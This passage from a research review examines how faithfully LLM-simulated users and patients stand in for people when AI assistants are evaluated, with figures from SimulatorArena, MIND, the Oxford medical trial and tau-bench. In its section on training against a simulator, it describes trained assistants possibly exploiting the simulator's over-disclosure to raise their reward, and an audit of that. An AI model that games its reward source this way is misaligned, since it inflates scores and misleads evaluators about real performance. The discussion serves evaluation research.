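| UserLM, larger version | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, the furthest from real users | 0.608 | 0.660 |

The figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences, so lower values mean the simulator is closer to real users. In coding, even the closest simulator was about nine times as far from real users as real users were from one another, and in writing the closest one was about 20 times as far. UserLM did best in writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

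When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users in coding conversations, the users it failed to reproduce were mostly terse, businesslike people who gave orders. Its simulated users were too friendly and grateful, and they said hello and goodbye too often. Across the simulators, the way users made requests and supplied background was more realistic than their style. This is mildly encouraging for tests of information gathering, which depend heavily on when users supply background.

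Part of the gap may have arisen because the real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated users talked to a Qwen model. The simulators were also given only a goal, so the study describes their default behaviour, not how they behave with a detailed persona. Still, the gap is too large to safely assume that a simulator will produce a realistic mix of people without being told to.

Using two simulators with different habits can help a little. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence in coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226. Pairing simulators with similar habits did not help.

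They also trained a simple classifier on the descriptions from each simulator and from real users. On conversations it hadn't seen, it distinguished simulated users from real ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. The simulator built by Matos and colleagues wasn't tested, so the result doesn't contradict the 55% that human judges achieved. But a classifier trained on thousands of conversations can detect patterns that aren't noticeable in any single conversation.

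A few hundred real conversations are too few to fill 500 groups, but an evaluator can still use them to compare real and simulated users on behaviour that is easy to count. Useful measures include words per message, facts volunteered before any question, answers of "I don't know", and when people leave. The evaluator should compare the full distribution of each measure, because an average of 20 words per message could come from users who all write about 20 words or from a mixture of two-word replies and long stories.

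### Whether simulators and people agree about the tested systems

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison of simulators' and people's ratings of AI assistants. It contains 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine assistants. In 450 conversations the assistant tutored the participant in mathematics, and in 459 it helped write a document, such as an email or a blog post. Participants chose their own problems and topics, and afterwards rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

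GPT-4o then played each person in a new conversation with the same assistant about the same task, and GPT-4o in a separate role rated the assistant on the same scale. Without a description of the person, the simulator was wordy and polite. Its tutoring messages averaged 90 words, compared with 16 for people's messages. Dou and colleagues therefore added a profile of each person, which could include their knowledge, writing style and way of interacting. The profile that worked best in tutoring reduced the average to 24 words.

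They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same *n* items:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks, and the formula assumes no ties. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Profiles raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. A simulated conversation cost less than 3% as much as one with a person.

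These correlations compare 27 group averages, not individual ratings. Each tutoring group contains one assistant's conversations about problems of one difficulty level, and each writing group contains one assistant's conversations about one type of document. Each group has about 16 conversations. The correlations differ greatly at other levels of aggregation.

| Items compared | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, profile |
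|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The top row shows that the simulator was poor at predicting how a particular person would rate a conversation. Some of this error is unavoidable because people differ. Of the 34 pairs of participants who had the same tutor and the same problem, 56% gave ratings more than one point apart. Averaging over a group cancels out much of that variation.

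A developer choosing between systems needs the bottom row. In tutoring, even without profiles, the simulator ranked the assistants almost exactly as people did. Adding profiles made the ranking slightly worse, but with nine assistants, a few changes of place account for the difference. In document writing, the rankings hardly matched even with profiles, probably mainly because people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings within 0.4 points of one another, which left little difference to rank them by. The correlation over 27 groups can also rise because the simulator and people agree on which problems or documents are difficult, but that agreement doesn't help anyone choose an assistant.

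The improvement from profiles may also be smaller than it looks. Dou and colleagues tried several kinds of profile and reported the best one for each task, but they chose and scored it with the same human ratings. In document writing, giving the simulator only a range for message length raised the correlation to 0.71, as much as the complete profile did.

### Profiles taken from the same conversations

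*SimulatorArena* built its profiles from the same conversations that the simulator then reproduced. GPT-4o read each person's conversation and recorded, for example, which concepts they struggled with and how they expressed frustration. Someone with a bad tutor is likely to show more frustration, so the profile may partly reflect how well that tutor performed. If the simulator is then paired with the same tutor and the rater gives the tutor a low score, part of the agreement with the human rating may come from that information in the profile.

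An evaluator testing a new system has no such conversation to draw on. Dou and colleagues reused a fixed set of profiles to rank 18 assistants, including newer ones such as GPT-5, but no people rated the assistants on those tasks. The ranking can't show whether the agreement also holds for these assistants.

*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested how well profiles transfer, using 147 people who had each held at least two conversations with an AI assistant. The simulator always received the task from one conversation, but the researchers varied where the description of the user's behaviour came from. A language model then scored how closely the simulated user matched the real one.

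Giving the simulator a description of a randomly chosen other person helped, probably because it made the simulator act less like an assistant. A description based on the same person's other conversation helped a little more when it was written by the models that the researchers had trained for this. A description based on the conversation being simulated helped much more than either. People's habits carry over from one conversation to another, but knowing them helps only modestly, so simulators of new conversations will probably match people less well than the figures from *SimulatorArena* suggest.

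### Realistic messages and useful ratings

*SimulatorArena* also shows that realism can be a poor predictor of agreement about tested systems. GPT-4o had to pick the real conversation from pairs containing one real and one simulated conversation. The table shows how far its accuracy was from the 50% expected by chance, so a lower figure means a more convincing simulator.

| Task and simulator | Distance from 50% | Correlation with human ratings (27 groups) |
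|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, no profile | 12.8 points | 0.61 |
| Tutoring, interaction profile | 14.5 points | 0.77 |
| Tutoring, writing-style profile and length range | 5.1 points | 0.63 |
| Writing, no profile | 38.0 points | 0.55 |
| Writing, complete profile | 31.8 points | 0.70 |
| Writing, interaction profile and length range | 6.8 points | 0.64 |

In both tasks, one simulator was the most convincing and a different one gave the ratings that agreed best with people's. In tutoring, copying a student's writing style made the messages look more real only when the simulator also had a range for message length, and it had little effect on the ratings with or without that range. The ratings depended more on how often the student asked for clarification or pushed back, presumably because this changed what the tutor had to do.

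A simulator that ranks assistants in the same order as people do won't necessarily produce the same results, either. If it rated every assistant two points higher than people did, the rank correlation would still be 1. In tutoring, Dou and colleagues also compared whether real and simulated students reached the right answer. They scored the match with macro F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers and equals 1 when every case matches. The interaction profile raised the score only from 0.61 to 0.67.

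### Language models as judges of fidelity

Many of these results depend on a language model's judgement, which also needs checking. *SimulatorArena* therefore had GPT-4o rate the original conversations between people and assistants too. Over the 27 groups, its ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the participants' own in tutoring and 0.89 in document writing, so it did not fully reproduce people's opinions even with real conversations. The simulator's 0.77 in tutoring is close to the 0.83 for real conversations, but its 0.70 in document writing is further below the 0.89, which leaves more room for errors by the simulator itself.

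In the study of user profiles, Mehri and colleagues checked the fidelity scores, from 1 to 10, that GPT-5.4 mini gave to simulated conversations. They compared two simulated versions of each of 100 real conversations and chose the more faithful one, without seeing the model's scores or knowing how each version had been produced. The model's scores matched their choice for 88 of the 100 pairs, compared with 50 expected from guessing. Agreement was 97.4% when the two scores were at least three points apart and 80.5% when they differed by one point.

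This is good support for using the judge to find large differences between simulators. The test left out pairs that the judge scored equally, so it doesn't measure how often the judge misses a difference that people can see. The researchers supplied the human labels themselves. The same model played the user, the assistant and the judge, so the judge might miss unnatural habits that it shares with the simulated user. Agreement about which version is better also doesn't show what a score of 6 means, or whether a simulator with that score is good enough for a particular test.

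*JFTA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models diagnose equipment faults, shows the same difference between ranking and scoring. Two people and a GPT model scored 50 replies from each of several simulated users. Their absolute scores differed, but all three ranked the same simulator first. They disagreed about the order of two others whose scores were close. A judge can also get the order wrong, which probably happened with the judge that gave stiff simulated patients its top score for naturalness.

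An evaluator can test a fact-checking judge by planting errors in correct replies, such as an invented symptom or a fact that nobody asked for, and counting how many the judge finds. False alarms matter as much as missed errors when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 replies contain a fabrication, a judge that flags 90% of fabrications and 2% of correct replies will flag 9 real errors and about 20 correct replies. It will report an error rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. A person can remove the false alarms by reading the 29 flagged replies, and can roughly estimate how many errors the judge missed by checking a random sample of the rest.

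## How simulator errors distort scores and rankings

Two simulators with the same error rate can distort a test very differently. Some errors raise or lower every system's score without changing the ranking, while others help one system more than another and can rank the wrong one first.

| Error | Usual effect on scores | Systems that gain in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Over-disclosure | Raises them | Those that ask too little |
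| Withholding | Lowers them | Those that ask too little, because good questions also go unanswered |
| Fabrication | Raises them if the invention fits the right answer, lowers them if not | Those that ignore replies, when the inventions mislead |
| Excess cooperation | Raises them | Those that ask many questions or tiresome ones |
| Excess articulacy | Raises them | Those that handle vague answers badly |
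| Uniformity | Either way | Those that suit the one kind of person the simulator plays |

### Facts given away and facts held back

In the simplest case, system A asks for a share *a* of the facts it needs, and system B asks for a smaller share *b*. The simulator answers every question correctly, but it also volunteers each fact that nobody asked for with probability *v*. On average, the two systems obtain these shares:

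$$a+(1-a)v\qquad\text{and}\qquad b+(1-b)v$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap between them:

$$(a-b)(1-v)$$

With *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.4 and *v* = 0.5, the simulator inflates A's share from 80% to 90% and B's from 40% to 70%, which halves the gap from 40 points to 20. B gains more because its questions left more facts for the simulator to volunteer. A system that asked no relevant questions would still collect half the facts.

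Now suppose the simulator volunteers nothing, and withholds each requested fact with probability *w*. The shares become *a*(1 − *w*) and *b*(1 − *w*), and the gap becomes (*a* − *b*)(1 − *w*). With *w* = 0.5, A obtains 40% and B 20%. The gap is 20 points again, but this time both scores are too low.

A simulator that makes both errors leaves a gap of (*a* − *b*)(1 − *v* − *w*). The order stays the same unless *v* and *w* add up to more than 1, which would mean that the simulator reveals a fact more often when nobody asks for it than when somebody does. But the errors shrink the gap, and an evaluator needs about four times as many cases to detect a gap half as large.

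Halving the gap in facts obtained doesn't necessarily halve the gap in diagnoses. Suppose three facts bear on a diagnosis and each system obtains each one independently at the rates above.

| What the diagnosis requires | A and B, nothing volunteered | Gap | A and B, half volunteered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three facts | 51.2% and 6.4% | 44.8 points | 72.9% and 34.3% | 38.6 points |
| Any one of the three | 99.2% and 78.4% | 20.8 points | 99.9% and 97.3% | 2.6 points |

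When any one fact is enough, the same over-disclosure almost erases the difference between the systems. A simulator that reveals too much therefore distorts comparisons most in easy cases.

The five test conditions do not expose this error by themselves. The run with uninformative replies contains no facts, so anything the simulator volunteers in the free conversation counts as a benefit of asking. An evaluator can measure the effect of the volunteered facts with a second clean list that leaves them out. If a system gets 78 cases right with the full list and 66 with the shorter one, the volunteered facts account for 12 of the correct cases.

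### How a ranking reverses

The formulas assume that the simulator is equally generous to both systems, but generosity usually depends on the question. Suppose a case has ten hidden facts. One system asks six specific questions and gets one fact for each, whether it is asking the simulator or a person. The other writes "tell me everything". The simulator replies with nine facts, while a person mentions two and waits for the next question. The second system therefore wins nine to six in simulation but loses six to two with people.

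An overly strict simulator can cause the opposite reversal. If it deflects every open question, the second system learns none of the ten facts, even when real patients would have told a long story containing seven of them.

The closer two systems are, the fewer extra facts a simulator has to volunteer to the weaker one to reverse their ranking. If A asks for 80% of the facts (*a* = 0.8) and B asks for 40% (*b* = 0.4), a simulator that volunteers nothing to A must volunteer more than two-thirds of the facts B didn't ask for before B overtakes A. If they ask for 62% and 60%, it only has to volunteer more than 5% of them.

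An audit should therefore report errors separately for each tested system. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark based on general practice consultations, comes close to this. Two senior physicians checked 32 conversations, two from each of the 16 tested models. In each pair, one patient had a standard persona and the other a challenging one, such as poor recall or disorientation. The physicians judged 93.8% of the patients' turns realistic. But two conversations per model are too few to show whether the simulator's errors helped some models more than others.

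### Invented and exaggerated symptoms

A detail that the simulated patient invents can raise or lower a system's score. In a case of giant cell arteritis, invented jaw pain makes the diagnosis easier to recognize and an invented fall makes it harder, but neither affects a system that ignores the reply.

In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the information given to a simulator of laboratory results affected the score of a larger model that used those results, but not of a small model that made little use of them. The small model diagnosed 20.7% of cases correctly with real results, 19.3% with simulated results and 19.6% with none. The larger model was tested on 175 cases of conditions that laboratory tests usually settle. Its top five diagnoses included the right one 9.1 percentage points more often when the simulator was given the later history and the diagnosis than when it was given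 only the patient's sex and complaint. The small model showed no such difference on those cases.

This part of the study was exploratory, but the reasoning also applies to patients' replies. When the simulator invents a detail, a system that uses replies well gains more if the detail is helpful and loses more if it is misleading. A comparison between that system and one that uses replies poorly can therefore depend on which kind of detail the simulator tends to invent.

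Exaggeration is a subtler error, because each reply may be plausible. In *The Average Patient* (2026), one assessment system interviewed simulated psychiatric patients and rated their depression on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire. When the patients had real symptom profiles, the system placed 42% to 61% of them in the right severity band, depending on the model that played the patient. It placed only 20% to 26% correctly when the instructions merely stated a severity.

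Almost all of the additional errors were overestimates. When the instructions called for mild to moderately severe depression, the system rated the patient above that band in 99% to 100% of interviews. The system may have accurately rated what it heard, since the simulated patients could have acted more depressed than instructed, but the mismatch still lowers its score. With these patients, a system that tends to underrate depression could even score higher than an accurate one, because its error would offset theirs.

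### Too willing, too clear and too alike

A simulated user who never quits inflates the scores of systems that ask too many questions. Suppose one system asks about the decisive symptom in its fourth question and another in its twelfth. Both get credit if the simulated user keeps answering, but with people who give up after six questions, only the first system would learn about the symptom. A turn limit corrects for this only if it matches real users' patience, which may itself depend on how sensible the questions seem.

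Articulate replies make the tested system's task easier. If a simulated patient gives the exact name and dose of a medicine, the system doesn't have to work out what "the little white pill" might be. This raises scores, most of all for systems that would have failed to follow up the vague answer.

Uniform simulated patients combine these problems because they show only part of the population. In the earlier example, 100 real patients included 40 detailed, 35 terse and 25 confused ones, while 100 simulated patients included 90 detailed, 8 terse and 2 confused ones. Suppose two systems have the success rates in the first three rows below.

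| Patients | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 90% | 80% |
| Terse | 60% | 75% |
| Confused | 40% | 65% |
| Simulated mix | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| Real mix | 67.0% | 74.5% |

A leads by 7.3 points in simulation but trails by 7.5 with the real mix of patients. This reversal could occur even if the simulator portrayed each kind of patient perfectly, because the only error is in their proportions. Reporting results for each kind of patient would reveal the problem.

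Simulated patients can also be too alike in their symptoms. In *The Average Patient*, simulated patients with real profiles lacked only 18.8% of the first eight PHQ-9 symptoms. An assessor that marked every symptom as present for every patient would therefore match the profiles 81% of the time. The tested system matched them on 96% to 98% of symptoms, so its interviews added about 15 to 17 percentage points to that baseline.

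### Stereotyped patients

When the same model writes the case files and plays the patients, it may make symptoms and habits predictable from a patient's demographic group. A tested system can then score well by guessing from the group instead of asking.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes*, summarizes an audit of this problem posted as a preprint on medRxiv. The researchers simulated screening interviews for pre-exposure prophylaxis, medicine that prevents HIV infection. They varied six demographic factors to create 216 combinations and ran 20 conversations with fixed questions for each combination, for a total of 4,320.

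Anal sex, which matters in judging a person's exposure to HIV, appeared in 100% of the cases for gay men, 83% for bisexual men and 3% for heterosexual men. Suppose a tested system never asks about it and assumes "yes" for the first two groups and "no" for the third. With equal numbers of men in each group, it would be right about 93% of the time. A system that asks everyone could gain at most seven percentage points in accuracy and would be marked down for longer interviews, even though asking everyone is how it would identify the heterosexual man who needs the medicine.

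The audit also examined the written case files separately from the model's portrayal of the patients. The model wrote women as heavier drinkers in the case files but portrayed them as lighter drinkers in conversation, and the two biases cancelled out in the finished interviews. An evaluator who checked only the conversations would have missed both. Even so, a tested system that accurately records what the patient says may still be wrong according to the file.

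Demographic factors predicted five of nine improvised answers when the model both wrote and played the case, but only two of nine with control cases. Fixing the facts in advance therefore seems to reduce the problem without removing it. The audit covered a single medical situation, so these rates may not apply to others.

More capable models do not necessarily avoid stereotypes. HospiMedica's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models* describes work at Flinders University in which two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, wrote 36,000 short cases. Both reproduced racial and gender stereotypes for common conditions.

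Evaluators can compare generated patients with national health surveys. *PsychBench* (Keough, 2026) did this for 28,800 psychiatric profiles from four models, divided into 120 demographic groups. A more direct way to test how a model plays a patient is to change only the patient's sex, race or sexual orientation and see whether the replies change in ways the case facts don't justify.

### Changing the simulator and nothing else

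The most direct way to measure a simulator's influence is to replace it and rerun the same systems on the same cases. *PULSE-CARE* (Dutta, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited tests that use simulated patients. According to a summary by Zhu and colleagues, scores changed substantially when a different simulator played the patient, so each score holds only for the simulator used to obtain it. In τ-bench, a customer service test, swapping the model that played the user changed scores by nine points.

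The results in *MIND* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) look more reassuring at first. The MIND system questions psychiatric patients for up to ten turns, then chooses among depression, anxiety, a mixture of the two and other conditions. The researchers tested it and 14 other systems on simulated patients based on 400 hospital records. MIND's lead over a rival, DDO, stayed between 8.5 and 8.9 points whether GLM 4.7 or Llama-3-8B played the patient.

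The main results used two simulators, PsySim-Std and PsySim-Adapt. PsySim-Adapt did worse in an audit. It reported symptoms outside the patient's profile at a rate of 5.4%, compared with 3.1% for PsySim-Std, and scored lower on whether its replies answered the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for the six best systems under PsySim-Std.

| System | PsySim-Std | PsySim-Adapt |
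|---|---|---|
| MIND, 8 billion parameters | 69.0 | 59.8 |
| DoctorAgent-RL | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| DDO | 60.0 | 49.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 55.5 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with MIND's initial training data | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| MIND, 4 billion parameters | 52.0 | 45.0 |

These figures are compatible with *PULSE-CARE*. All 15 systems lost between 7 and 12 points when the simulator changed, so a claim that MIND diagnoses 69% of patients depends heavily on the simulator. The claim that MIND beats its rivals is much safer, because every system's score fell and MIND's lead was almost as large as the typical drop.

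The last three systems in the table finished in the opposite order under the second simulator. Chance may have contributed, since these systems were within 3.5 points of one another and a score near 50% on 400 cases has a margin of error of about five points. An evaluator who had used only one of the simulators would have had little reason to rank the three.

Changing the simulator's underlying model also seems to affect results less than changing how the simulated patient behaves. MIND's lead over DDO was 9 points with PsySim-Std and barely changed when the simulator ran on GLM or Llama. With PsySim-Adapt, that lead grew to 10.4 points, while MIND's lead over DoctorAgent-RL shrank from 8.8 to 7.3. These changes are still small, but a second simulator that differs in talkativeness, recall or patience is more likely to expose a system that depends on one kind of reply than one that differs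 only in its underlying model.

Agreement between simulators cannot rule out an error they all share. If every model playing the patient answers ten questions without complaint, comparing them won't show what happens when real people don't. Li and colleagues therefore also tested MIND on MDD-5k, a public set of finished dialogues, where it diagnosed 53.8% of cases correctly and DDO 48.6%. Because the dialogues were already finished, simulator reactions couldn't affect the scores, but the test also couldn't measure how well either system asks questions. The result suggests that part of MIND's advantage comes from using information well, regardless of who asked for it.

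### Simulators related to the tested system

A tested system may do better with a simulator from its own model family because the two have learnt similar phrasing. For example, MIND and its simulated patients can both run on Qwen3 models. Li and colleagues report that the systems' ranking stayed the same when they were paired with simulators from other families.

An evaluator can measure how the pairing of system and simulator affects scores by testing systems from two families with simulators from both. For example, system A might score 68% and system B 64% with a simulator from A's family, but 60% and 62% with one from B's. Changing the simulator lowers A's score by eight points and B's by two, so the difference between them shifts by six points. That is more than A's four-point lead with the first simulator or B's two-point lead with the second.

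The six points could have a cause other than kinship. A may ask broader questions, and the first simulator may give fuller answers to them. Testing several systems from each family, and adding a simulator from a third family, would help separate these explanations.

### Training against a simulator

Simulator errors do more harm when a system is trained against the simulator. Random over-disclosure helps every system to some extent, but a system rewarded for obtaining facts will learn whichever phrasing makes the simulator disclose the most. An error that was equally available to every system then gives the trained one an advantage.

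In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about images that users wanted to create. They split each description of a photograph into at least 20 details, hid 1 to 15 of them, and turned the rest into a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulator that had the complete description. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final instructions for the image.

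The researchers trained one version with a patient user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient one, who could stop at any point. If *B* is the number of questions the assistant may ask and *p* the number the impatient user answers, then

$$P(p\le b)=\left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

for any *b* from 1 to *B*. With 10 questions available, the user answers at most five about 35% of the time. On average the impatient user answers roughly two-thirds of the questions.

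The table shows the share of hidden details recovered for 78 new images. The assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail.

| Assistant | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% | About 28% |
| Trained with the patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with the impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

Training hardly improved guessing in the no-question condition, so the gains came from the conversations. The untrained assistant did no worse when the user stopped early, so its later questions had recovered almost nothing. Training with the impatient user gave no advantage with impatient users. When the trained assistants could choose when to stop, they recovered 7 to 13 points less than with a fixed number of questions. Training had always fixed that number, so it never rewarded a good decision about when to stop.

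The trained assistants' questions were also 22 to 37 words longer on average, so each question might have been drawing out several details at once. To check whether the assistants were exploiting the simulator this way, the researchers had a model classify 667 of the simulator's answers to each trained assistant.

| Measure | Trained with the patient user | Trained with the impatient user |
|---|---|---|
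| Average number of hidden details revealed in one answer | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Share of answers that revealed more than one | 31% | 20% |
| Revealed details the question asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Revealed details the question asked for by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Revealed details the simulator volunteered | 1% | 3% |

Pranav M R and colleagues conclude that the assistants largely obtained details by asking for them. The low rate of volunteered details supports this less strongly than it appears to. A question counted as asking "by topic" if it named an object but not the property, so a request to describe the sign would cover its colour, shape, condition and lettering. The researchers had told the simulator to give one detail at a time, yet it gave two or more in 31% of its answers to the first assistant. A person might have given fewer. The audit also left out the untrained assistant,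 so it can't show whether training made these multiple disclosures more common, and the same Gemini model served as both user and judge.

A study with people provides stronger evidence. 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered questions from either the untrained assistant or the one trained with the patient user. Participants could stop at any time and answered at most 15 questions. The trained assistant's final descriptions and images resembled the originals more closely, so it had learnt something that also worked with people.

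The trained assistant's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. The researchers measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two numerical representations point in the same direction. Across four comparisons of text and images, the advantage was 0.014 to 0.034 with people, while in the simulated conversations it was at least 0.040. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because people wrote fuller requests and left less for the assistant to ask about.

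People also answered fewer questions per round from the trained assistant than from the untrained one (2.8 compared with 4.9), which neither simulated user predicted. The impatient simulator stopped at random, regardless of how good the questions were. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, so some participants may have stopped because answering was more work. Even so, rounds with the trained assistant were shorter on average (440 seconds compared with 534).

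A medical study also found that gains from simulated training carried over to human partners. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists acted as patients for a trained system and for the model it started from. Independent raters scored the trained system's conversation higher in 46 of 60 matched pairs. The psychiatrists held back critical facts until the system had built rapport and asked targeted questions, so the result is weaker evidence about patients who mention those facts at once or never mention them.

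Training on simulated patients does not always transfer well. In *The Average Patient*, a screening model trained on simulated patients was less accurate, and its estimated probabilities were less reliable, than one trained on real respondents with matching total scores.

A developer who trains a system with one simulator should test it with another that was not used in training, preferably one with different rules for answering open questions and for ending the conversation. If most of the improvement disappears, the system has probably learnt behaviour that only works with the first simulator. The developer can then rewrite the system's broad questions as single, specific ones and send them to the original simulator to see how much of the gain came from answers that revealed several facts at once.

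## What changes when people replace the simulator

To find a fault that every simulator shares, an evaluator has to give people the same cases, have them use the same system being tested, and compare the outcomes with those from the simulators.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, made this comparison at the University of Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right care for each on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant read a scenario as if it were happening to them at home, chose the care they needed and named the conditions behind that choice.

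The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models, and ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the participant.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
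|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient consulting a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person consulting a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated patients overstated people's success by at least 26 percentage points in naming relevant conditions and 13 points in choosing care. The simulated patients chose care as well as the models did when the models were given the whole scenario, so the simulations showed no loss of accuracy from the conversation on that task. People who used their own methods chose care about as well as those who consulted a model, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

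If simulated scores were always too high by the same amount, an evaluator could subtract the difference. Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients' scores rose and fell with people's scores by fitting a line for each model across the ten scenarios. For choice of care, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that when simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, people did about 10 points better on average. Only GPT-4o's slope was clearly above zero. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, in the same order, so the simulated scores did not help predict which scenarios people would find hard.

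The slopes for care may understate the agreement a little. In 26 of the 30 pairs of scenario and model, the simulated patients chose the right care either all ten times or never. People's success rates were less extreme, so the slope would have been below 1 even if people and simulated patients had found the same scenarios difficult. The lack of variation is also a problem in itself, because ten conversations with this simulator revealed little more than one would have.

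### Where the information was lost

When the models had the whole scenario, they mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time. In conversations with people, they did so 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. About 26 points were therefore lost before the models made their suggestions, and at least another 34 were lost afterwards, when participants left a correct suggestion out of their answers.

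To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of scenario and model. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in seven of these, either unprompted or because the model asked, and added nothing in the other nine.

Missing facts were one cause, and the models' misuse of facts was another. Two people described the bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. The trial did not test the models on a clean list of the facts, so it could not separate the effects of missing facts from those of misused ones.

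The later loss has little to do with asking questions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so their choices were hardly better than random picks from the suggestions. An evaluator who scores only the person's final answer will blame the system's questions for some of this loss, and one who scores only the system's suggestions will miss it. Recording both scores lets the evaluator separate this loss from any caused by the system's questions.

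The simulated patient also had an advantage at this stage, because GPT-4o could have used its extensive medical knowledge to choose among the suggestions, even though the researchers told it that it had none. They tested only one prompt, adapted from Johri and colleagues, with no personas and no rules for revealing facts gradually. The result is strong evidence against this basic simulator, but a more carefully controlled one might do better.

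The trial's participants also differed from real patients, because they acted out illnesses without a patient's worry and had a written description to consult. Real patients might leave out more, or try harder to be understood. The models date from 2024, and newer ones ask more questions, which should reduce the early loss, but only another trial with people can show whether they now make better use of the advice.

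### Customer service with people as the customers

Much of the other evidence comes from *τ-bench*, the customer service test by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024). A simulator plays a customer by following written instructions. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, or only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available. The tested system has to find out what the customer wants, follow the shop's policy and change the order using software tools. A program then compares the shop's database with the correct final state. The 2024 version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

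For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play these customers. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, and 31 simulators played the same customers. The tested system, always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, completing up to 77.8%.

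In one retail task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the system asked for a name and postcode. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", then had trouble identifying the order, and needed eight turns in all. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, wrote that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

Four simulators trained to imitate users or write like people, including UserLM, produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the simulators had trouble following the task instructions, not because they were more realistic. For example, UserLM sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

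Simulated users also reveal more at the start in other tasks. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users about planning trips, planning meals, choosing gifts and learning a skill. People more often worked towards a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for everything at once, except when choosing gifts. The study compared behaviour, not task success, and the simulated users talked to a narrower range of assistants than the people did.

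### What the User-Sim Index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of fidelity into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

$$\mathrm{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\mathrm{ECE})+\mathrm{Eval}}{6}$$

The first four terms compare behaviour: communication style (*D₁*), how much information users give and when (*D₂*), how they seek or express clarity (*D₃*), and how they react when things go wrong (*D₄*). Each is an average of scores for simpler habits, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If *M* is the simulator's value for a habit and *H* is the human value, the score is

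$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. This gives a score of about 48, where 100 would mean the two rates were equal.

The last two terms concern results. *Eval* measures how closely a model's ratings of the conversations match people's. ECE (expected calibration error) measures *outcome calibration*, or how closely success rates with the simulator match success rates with people on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty, took the absolute difference between the two success rates in each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. An error of 0 means that the rates match in every group.

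| Component | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
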